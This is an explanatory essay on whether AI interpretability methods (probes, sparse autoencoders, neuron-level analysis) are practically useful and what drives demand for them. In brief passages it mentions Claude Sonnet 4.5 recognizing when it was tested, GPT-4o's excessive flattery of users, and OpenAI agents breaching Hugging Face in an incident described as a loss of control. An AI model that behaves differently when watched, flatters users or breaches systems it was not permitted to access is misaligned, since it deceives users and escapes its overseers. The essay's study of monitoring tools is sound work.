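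Probes were among the worst methods for steering, but at detection they did about as well as a language model that read the text, and perhaps slightly better. This fits with what companies have adopted, since Google and Anthropic use probes to detect dangerous requests. Sparse autoencoders did worse at detection than a program that just counted words, which scored 91%.

Poor labels explain much of the autoencoders' trouble detecting concepts. An automated system had labeled their features, often with particular words instead of broader ideas. When the researchers used labeled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, detection improved from 70% to 92%. But steering did not improve, so a feature that responds reliably to a concept may still be poor for steering.

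Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was too harsh on sparse autoencoders. They labelled features using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their posts by topic. A feature was labelled "baseball", for example, if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They then kept the best matches among features that seemed able to influence the model's output, and set the steering strength separately for each. The autoencoders did almost as well as LoRA fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting.

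This shows that some features are good for steering, but a company needs one for the particular behavior it wants to change. A shop that wants a friendlier chatbot has little use for a feature about baseball, however well it works. Because the researchers kept only the best matches, we don't know how often a company would find the feature it needed.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. That matters for understanding what autoencoders can do, but a company choosing between the two has no reason to care why prompting works better. Steering is more likely to be useful where prompting isn't a good substitute. For example, when Anthropic wanted to know how Claude would behave if Claude didn't realize it was being tested, it could hardly rely on telling the model that the situation was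 real. The benchmark didn't cover that kind of use.

### Why DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that simple probes detected harmful intent in users' messages better than sparse autoencoders did, including in messages unlike those in the training data. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

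Goodfire later had more success with autoencoders at Rakuten, where the best probes for detecting personal data took autoencoder features as input. The two cases involved different data and different things to detect, so both results could be right. Autoencoders may also be useful when nobody knows what to look for in the data, as in Anthropic's searches of training transcripts. But a team that already knows what it wants to detect should probably try an ordinary probe first.

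Cost is another reason to start with a probe. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who helped write the benchmark paper, estimated the cost of training Google's sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. The estimate appears in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to his rap about the dispute over these methods. Training the autoencoders took about 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, or roughly 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations. One chip performing 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would need about 175,000 hours. At a rental price of $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, the total would be $210,000 to $350,000, excluding the cost of running Gemma and storing its activations.

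Anyone can download a large collection of autoencoders already trained for Gemma 2, so a company using that model doesn't have to pay to train them again. A company with its own model would have to train new ones, though it might need only a few. By comparison, Wu and colleagues used 144 training examples for each concept. Each generated example cost less than $0.00006, so the examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

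In December 2025, Nanda and several colleagues called for "pragmatic" interpretability. They concluded that trying to reverse-engineer whole models had not done enough for the field's near-term goals. They wanted researchers to start from a specific problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and use that task to check quickly whether a method helps.

Potts thinks they may have given up too soon on their original goal of fully reverse-engineering a large model. They had spent about four years on it, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took 40 or even 400. But he agrees that pursuing smaller practical successes makes more sense if the aim is to improve safety.

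Potts also thinks fashion had too much influence on the field. From about May 2024 to March 2025, he often met junior researchers who thought sparse autoencoders were the only possible approach to interpretability. Most negative results made little difference until well-known supporters of the method began to criticize it, and then interest collapsed quickly. Potts isn't a neutral observer, because he worked on both the negative results and a competing family of methods. If he is right, many researchers spent that year on a method that few people had compared with simpler alternatives.

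### Incentives, methods and deployment

In the most recent diagnosis, Orgad and colleagues argue that the field lacks good standards for judging its work more than it lacks methods. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that anyone could use it. If they do show a practical use, reviewers may dismiss the work as "merely engineering." In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve on established benchmarks, but interpretability has few that all its researchers accept.

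These incentives affect how researchers test their methods. Many studies of circuits look at how a model chooses a single next token, while a real chatbot writes hundreds of tokens. Researchers also tend to compare interpretability methods only with one another. Suppose a new steering method raises a chatbot's politeness score to 60, up from 50 with an older steering method. The new method is still of little use to a company that could reach 80 by adding a sentence to the prompt.

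Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. The figure for the whole field could be higher, because people submitting to this workshop had a reason to emphasize practical uses. But a paper counted even if only one reviewer flagged it, and the other reviewers may have disagreed.

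Even a useful method can be hard to deploy. Engineers may need to learn specialized software and understand a model's internals, and most methods don't work on closed models. The results may also be unusable to anyone outside the field. If a shop's support chatbot promises refunds that the shop doesn't offer, its developer needs to know what caused the error and what to change, and learning that layers 7 and 9 interact helps little with either.

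These problems reinforce one another. When few companies deploy a method, researchers get little feedback on where it fails, so they keep testing it on the same artificial tasks.

Orgad and colleagues respond to several objections, including one from some researchers who think safety is the only goal that matters and worry that using interpretability to improve models could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Ségerie once shared this worry but later decided he had probably been wrong. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader goal that includes better performance as well as safety.

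Orgad and colleagues take more seriously the objection that interpretability may not be able to beat simpler methods. They concede that for many lines of research, there is no decisive evidence that it can. They answer that the field is young and that some of its methods already work. In one 2025 study, researchers traced which demonstrations helped or harmed a robot's training, and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. But Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that such successes make up a fairly small part of the literature.

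### Some findings become part of ordinary engineering

Companies may use more interpretability research than critics think, because a finding can become part of a model's design. Induction heads, for example, are parts of a language model that help it continue sequences such as "ABABA." Orgad and colleagues credit the discovery of these heads with influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. A company could run a model based on Mamba without knowing that interpretability research had contributed to it.

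*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives several similar examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to help design one of the best image classifiers of the time. Later researchers studied how transformers keep track of word order, found problems with the original method, and developed better methods that helped language models handle much longer texts.

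Potts wrote this in August 2025 for a meeting organized by Goodfire and Anthropic. His examples are good evidence that studying models can lead to better ones. But he also counts informal analysis, such as noticing odd patterns in a model's attention and experimenting until performance improves, as interpretability. Under such a broad definition, almost any improvement in AI would involve interpretability. Someone can accept all of his examples and still doubt that sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis are worth the effort.

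Some skeptics believe that neural networks are too complex to explain usefully. Potts replies that researchers built these networks and can observe every step of their calculations, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite their complexity. AI researchers do have better access to what they study, but that doesn't guarantee that a short explanation exists. A complete record of billions of calculations would be accurate without helping anyone understand them.

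The criticism Potts found hardest to answer was that interpretability hadn't made AI safer. His example was GPT-4o, which began to flatter users excessively in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions given to the model. Interpretability doesn't seem to have helped with either. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for when such tests stopped working.

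### Which criticisms still hold?

That time may have come sooner than Potts expected, because the following month Anthropic used interpretability on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognized when it was being tested. This partly answers Potts's concern, because the methods provided evidence that ordinary tests couldn't. But he was looking for a case where interpretability helped solve a safety problem, and a finding that doesn't change a model or delay its release falls short of that.

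Google and Anthropic now screen messages with probes, so the claim that nobody uses interpretability in leading AI products is out of date. Researchers disagree about how much credit the field deserves for this. Some treat probes as ordinary classifiers, because a developer can train a probe and act on its scores without learning anything about how the model works. On that view, DeepMind's comparison was a negative result for interpretability as a whole, not just for sparse autoencoders. This seems too strict, because academics developed probes to study what networks represent. But the success of probes doesn't show that more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer a model will also be useful.

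Whether people can usually do better without interpretability, as Ségerie claimed, now depends on the task. The claim still seems right for everyday changes to a chatbot's behavior, which a company can make with a better prompt. It is wrong for screening very large numbers of messages, where probes cost far less to run than language models. Researchers have less evidence about tasks that require understanding why a model did something, partly because it is hard to design a fair test with a known right answer.

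Evaluation has improved since Casper's series. Wu and colleagues tested interpretability methods against ordinary ones across hundreds of concepts, and Google's researchers compared the errors and costs of their probes with those of language models. Commercial products such as Goodfire's have received less independent scrutiny.

Access to model internals has changed the least. Even when the published research is good, a hospital that rents a closed chatbot can use a probe only if the vendor offers it as a feature, or the hospital switches to an open-weight model and finds someone who can run it.

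## Does demand appear only after the tools mature?

Demand for interpretability often exists before the tools mature, but companies seldom use or buy a tool widely until it is easier or cheaper than what they already do. US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit decades before SHAP existed. AI companies added probes to their products about ten years after academics started using them on language models, once other ways of checking every message had become expensive. The claim that demand appears only after the tools mature is most accurate for commercial products, because the first attempts to sell mechanistic interpretability failed partly because they lacked working methods.

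### Three views of where demand comes from

On the tools-first view, companies won't ask for something until they can see it working. In 2026, a researcher who designs neural networks to be easier to interpret argued that showing people a better option creates demand for it. They think fully interpretable models would support a multi-billion-dollar industry even if they were ten times less efficient, because banks, hospitals and power companies would want them for high-stakes work. Single-task models are also fairly small (10 to 150 million parameters for many medical imaging models), so their users could accept some loss of efficiency.

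The researcher compares this with two episodes in American history. In 1987, the American College of Radiology began offering voluntary accreditation for the image quality of mammograms (breast X-rays). Only half of the facilities applied, and half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992. In 1982, seven people died after taking Tylenol painkillers that someone had laced with cyanide. Within two months, the Food and Drug Administration required tamper-evident packaging. It could act that quickly because manufacturers already knew how to make such packaging.

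These episodes show that regulators can act faster when a working tool exists, but they are weaker evidence that the tool creates the demand. Only about a quarter of mammography facilities earned accreditation under the voluntary scheme, and it took a law to bring in the rest. Drug companies could have used tamper-evident packaging before 1982, but it became standard only after seven deaths.

The prediction about interpretable AI is also hard to test, because nobody has built the product. The researcher estimates that the new networks are at worst about 15% slower than ordinary ones, but admits that nobody can fully interpret them yet. No multi-billion-dollar industry exists so far, but we would expect that whether customers were waiting for the tool or didn't want it.

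Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes a broader argument for building tools before there is demand. It compares interpretability tools to the microscope, which mattered most because it led to a deeper understanding of biology, and from there to uses far beyond optics. Richard Ngo made a similar point about electricity. Nobody could have asked for such uses in advance, so a lack of demand for a new scientific tool is weak evidence about its eventual value. Goodfire accepts that success isn't guaranteed, and the argument doesn't help a company decide what to buy this year.

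On the need-first view, companies already have a problem and use whatever solves it well enough. If this is right, we would expect them to use workarounds until a new tool is cheaper or more convenient, and to ignore impressive methods that don't solve their problems.

Others think that demand and tools develop together. A few companies with an urgent problem put up with a flawed tool, and their money and complaints lead to improvements that attract users with less urgent problems. If this is right, tools should change noticeably after the first companies adopt them.

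Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* makes a commercial argument that combines parts of these views. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over its competitors, especially in industries where explanations are particularly valuable, and that competitors who didn't want this should invest more in interpretability themselves. He thought demand already existed, because companies avoid AI in settings where a few mistakes could be very harmful, and because the law sometimes prevents them from using a model they can't explain, as in mortgage assessment.

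The mortgage example is partly right. US lenders can use complex models if they give accurate reasons for refusals, and SHAP can help them do this for a model that turns a list of facts into a score. Giving accurate reasons for a large language model's decision would be much harder, so the legal obstacle to using one is greater.

Amodei preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He didn't want governments to require an "AI MRI," his name for a thorough check of a model's internals, because the practice was so undeveloped that lawmakers wouldn't know what to ask for. He therefore expected any detailed legal requirement to come after the tools, as it did with mammograms.

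Twenty months later, Anthropic's best-documented use of interpretability in a product is the probes in its safety classifiers. The probes reduce computing costs, but they don't give customers the explanations that Amodei expected some industries to value.

### Four cases compared

The views make different predictions about the order in which a need, a method and routine use should appear.

| Case | When the need arose | When the method appeared | When use became routine |
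|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons for refused credit | 1970s, by law | Lenders could already use scorecards; SHAP came in 2017 | Decades before SHAP |
| Checking predictive models with SHAP | By 2020, probably earlier | 2017, building on a 2014 version of the idea | Studies describe more routine use since 2023 |
| Screening chatbot messages with probes | After chatbots became popular in late 2022 | Around 2016 | By January 2026 |
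| Selling tools for model internals | Unclear, with few willing buyers in 2023 | Sparse autoencoders for language models came in fall 2023 | Rakuten used Goodfire's probes by October 2025; wider use is unclear |

Credit refusals are the clearest evidence that a need can come before the tools. The law created a need for reasons, but SHAP became useful for finding them only when lenders wanted models more complex than scorecards. Demand for SHAP therefore depended on these newer models as well as on the law, and a lender that still uses a scorecard has little reason to want SHAP, however good it gets.

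Bhatt and colleagues found that data scientists without explanation tools already knew what they wanted them for, such as debugging a model or getting it past an internal audit. This is evidence against the view that demand follows mature tools, although the six years between SHAP's publication and the first studies describing routine use seem to support it. The actual delay was probably shorter, since a company could have used SHAP routinely for some time before a researcher interviewed anyone there.

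The mathematics behind SHAP dates from 1953, when Lloyd Shapley published his formula, but the software still had to become fast and convenient. When its maintenance faltered, users repaired it themselves, which fits the view that needs and tools develop together.

Probes are the hardest case for the view that demand appears only after the tools mature, because the basic method was available for years before AI companies had much use for it. Then chatbots attracted millions of users, and companies had to check enormous numbers of messages for dangerous requests. Checking them with separate language models was expensive, so companies had a strong reason to look for a cheaper method.

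But the probes of 2016 weren't ready for this job. An averaging probe missed almost all the attacks hidden in very long requests, so Google's researchers had to design a new probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes training probes on long text as a difficult engineering problem even with strong infrastructure. The researchers also trained probes from many random starting points and kept the best ones. A university lab studying grammar would have had little reason to do all this. Google needed the tool before it was mature, and that need was part of why the company funded its development.

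The market for products for studying model internals is the best evidence for the view that demand appears only after the tools mature. The 2023 attempt to sell such products failed partly because the methods weren't ready, and Goodfire found customers only after researchers had developed sparse autoencoders for language models.

Leap Labs expected a future need for interpretability, but that wasn't enough to build the business it first described. In its 2023 launch post, *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup*, the company predicted that governments and companies would audit powerful models more explicitly, at least for bias. It wanted to put an interpretability system into the development process of every leading AI lab. Two years later, its main product was a tool for making scientific discoveries.

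OpenAI's interest in Goodfire fits the tools-first view less well, because it followed an emergency. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also admitted that the researchers lacked good ways to understand what large groups of agents were doing and why.

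When OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire that summer, they had an urgent need but no adequate tool, and Goodfire hadn't publicly shown that its methods could explain an incident like this one. The pressure grew in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control."

### Needing a tool and paying for it

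A company can need a solution for years without being willing to pay for one. Before OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, expert testers had noticed that its behavior felt "off." Goodfire argues that interpretability tools could have helped OpenAI trace this vague impression to a specific change in the model. Goodfire sells such tools, so it has an interest in saying this, but the example still shows a latent need, because the testers had no good way to investigate what they had noticed.

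Whether a company pays depends on how much better the tool is than the best alternative. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly promises 50 refunds a month, and each mistake costs the shop $20. A text filter costs $100 a month and prevents 40% of the mistakes. An interpretability tool costs $1,000 a month and prevents 90%. The shop's monthly gain from choosing the tool over the filter is:

$$\text{gain} = N \times c \times (e_{\text{tool}} - e_{\text{filter}}) - (p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{filter}})$$

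*N* is the number of mistakes a month, *c* is the cost of each mistake, *e* is the share of mistakes a product prevents, and *p* is the product's price. The tool prevents an extra $500 of losses but costs an extra $900, so choosing it would lose the shop $400 a month.

| Change | Mistakes a month | Share the tool prevents | Price of the tool | Monthly gain over the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 90% | $1,000 | −$400 |
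| The tool becomes perfect | 50 | 100% | $1,000 | −$300 |
| The tool gets cheaper | 50 | 90% | $300 | $300 |
| The problem gets bigger | 500 | 90% | $1,000 | $4,100 |

Even a perfect tool wouldn't be worth buying at the original price, but it would be at a lower price or if there were ten times as many mistakes to prevent. This helps explain why probes became routine at Google and Anthropic even though they still miss many attacks. The companies have huge numbers of messages to check, and each check costs almost nothing.

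The cost of a tool should also include the time it takes to learn and run it. If a tool costs $1,000 a month and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends ten hours a month on it, the total doubles to $2,000 a month. A method can therefore be scientifically mature long before most companies can afford to use it.

A tool can also spread before people can rely on its results. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, more people chose an explanation method for its convenience or documentation than for the research behind it. Many companies use SHAP even though researchers keep finding that people misread its charts. SHAP supports the claim that demand follows maturity if "mature" means easy to use, but contradicts it if "mature" means that ordinary users reliably draw the right conclusions.

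### Why the dates don't settle the question

Even if we had exact dates, we couldn't determine from them alone what caused a tool to spread. Between 2017 and 2023, SHAP's software improved, while companies hired more responsible AI specialists and began preparing for new EU rules. Any of these changes could have increased SHAP's use, and they probably reinforced one another.

The events that led to OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire were even closer together. OpenAI announced the agreement on November 16, 2026, about a month after Cammarata's research came out on October 15. The breach and the first talks came before the research, so the research doesn't appear to have created the demand by itself. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Sam Altman had also pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, after a similar pledge from Anthropic. The research may still have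 mattered, since The Information reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks.

Methods also tend to mature gradually, so giving a single date for their maturity can be misleading. In the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a skeptic judged the methods of the time far from useful, but accepted that they could become useful by slowly getting more powerful.

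The reasoning also becomes circular if we call a tool mature only once many companies use it, because widespread demand can then never come first. It would be better to define maturity separately from adoption, for example as beating the simplest alternative in a realistic test. By that standard, probes were ready to detect many concepts by early 2025, when Wu and colleagues found that probes did about as well as a language model that read the text. Sparse autoencoders weren't ready to steer chatbots, because simple prompts did much better. Yet Goodfire had already launched Ember, which was built around steering with sparse autoencoders, and investors had put $7 million into the company without waiting for a mature tool.

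Another problem is that SHAP, probes and Goodfire are all successes, well known because people adopted or funded them. A fair test would also include needs that never led to a tool and good tools that nobody wanted.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing similar companies that gained access to a tool at different times. Suppose SHAP's fast algorithm had worked with one popular decision-tree package a year before it worked with another, and lenders using either package had the same legal duties. If lenders using the first package adopted SHAP a year earlier, the better software was probably the reason. If both groups adopted it at the same time, right after an audit rule changed, the need to meet the rule probably mattered more. No one seems to have published a study like this for any interpretability tool.

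### Are the tools maturing quickly?

Mechanistic interpretability has matured slowly partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Researchers blamed superposition and trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. If most neurons are already readable, researchers may not need to train a second network to study the first.

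Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He had helped popularize it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces but not to a Doberman's, the Hindustan Times reports. He thinks other neurons come to detect related things as they learn. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy," then also "diy," and later the phrase "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy."

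Cammarata tested the idea on GPT-2 XL, an old language model with 307,200 neurons. In a random sample of 500, he estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. When he worked on the same model at OpenAI in 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons.

The bigger problem is that the two figures measure different things. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron and scored how well the explanation matched the neuron's activity. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The 1.7% comes from the most generous measure used in that project. The new figure is the share of neurons with one main meaning, and a neuron could have one main meaning even if a short explanation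 didn't predict its activity well.

GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so the whole increase must come from better tools, including modern AI assistants, and a different idea of what counts as one meaning. Cammarata also reports that about 90% of the neurons in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and treats any single score as a rough guide.

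Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability." According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. He also worries that researchers could understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For instance, a neuron for pointed objects might do something dangerous when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This matters for safety because a rare exception could be the behavior that researchers most need to find.

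Later research supports part of Cammarata's argument. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a larger Qwen model. Each time the model ran, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were testing, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a given passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

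Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron had the same effect in two unrelated contexts, helping a model produce "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords.

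For companies, it matters more whether readable neurons are useful. In a second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. A company that can collect such examples is therefore probably still better off training a probe.

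Neurons look more promising when there are no labeled examples and nobody knows what to look for. Using them requires no extra training, and steering models with them worked about as well as using trained steering methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that the researchers had altered. If these results hold up on the largest models, the new methods could make audits cheaper while doing little for the screening that companies already do with probes.

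The reactions to Cammarata's essay suggest that demand can also respond to how mature a tool seems. In the responses Mowshowitz collected, some OpenAI employees called it a historic moment, while many interpretability specialists thought it was good but less important. Executives who decide what to buy may be closer to the first group. OpenAI announced its agreement with Goodfire a week before Shone and Dunlap published their tests of whether readable neurons are useful, so it didn't wait for that evidence.
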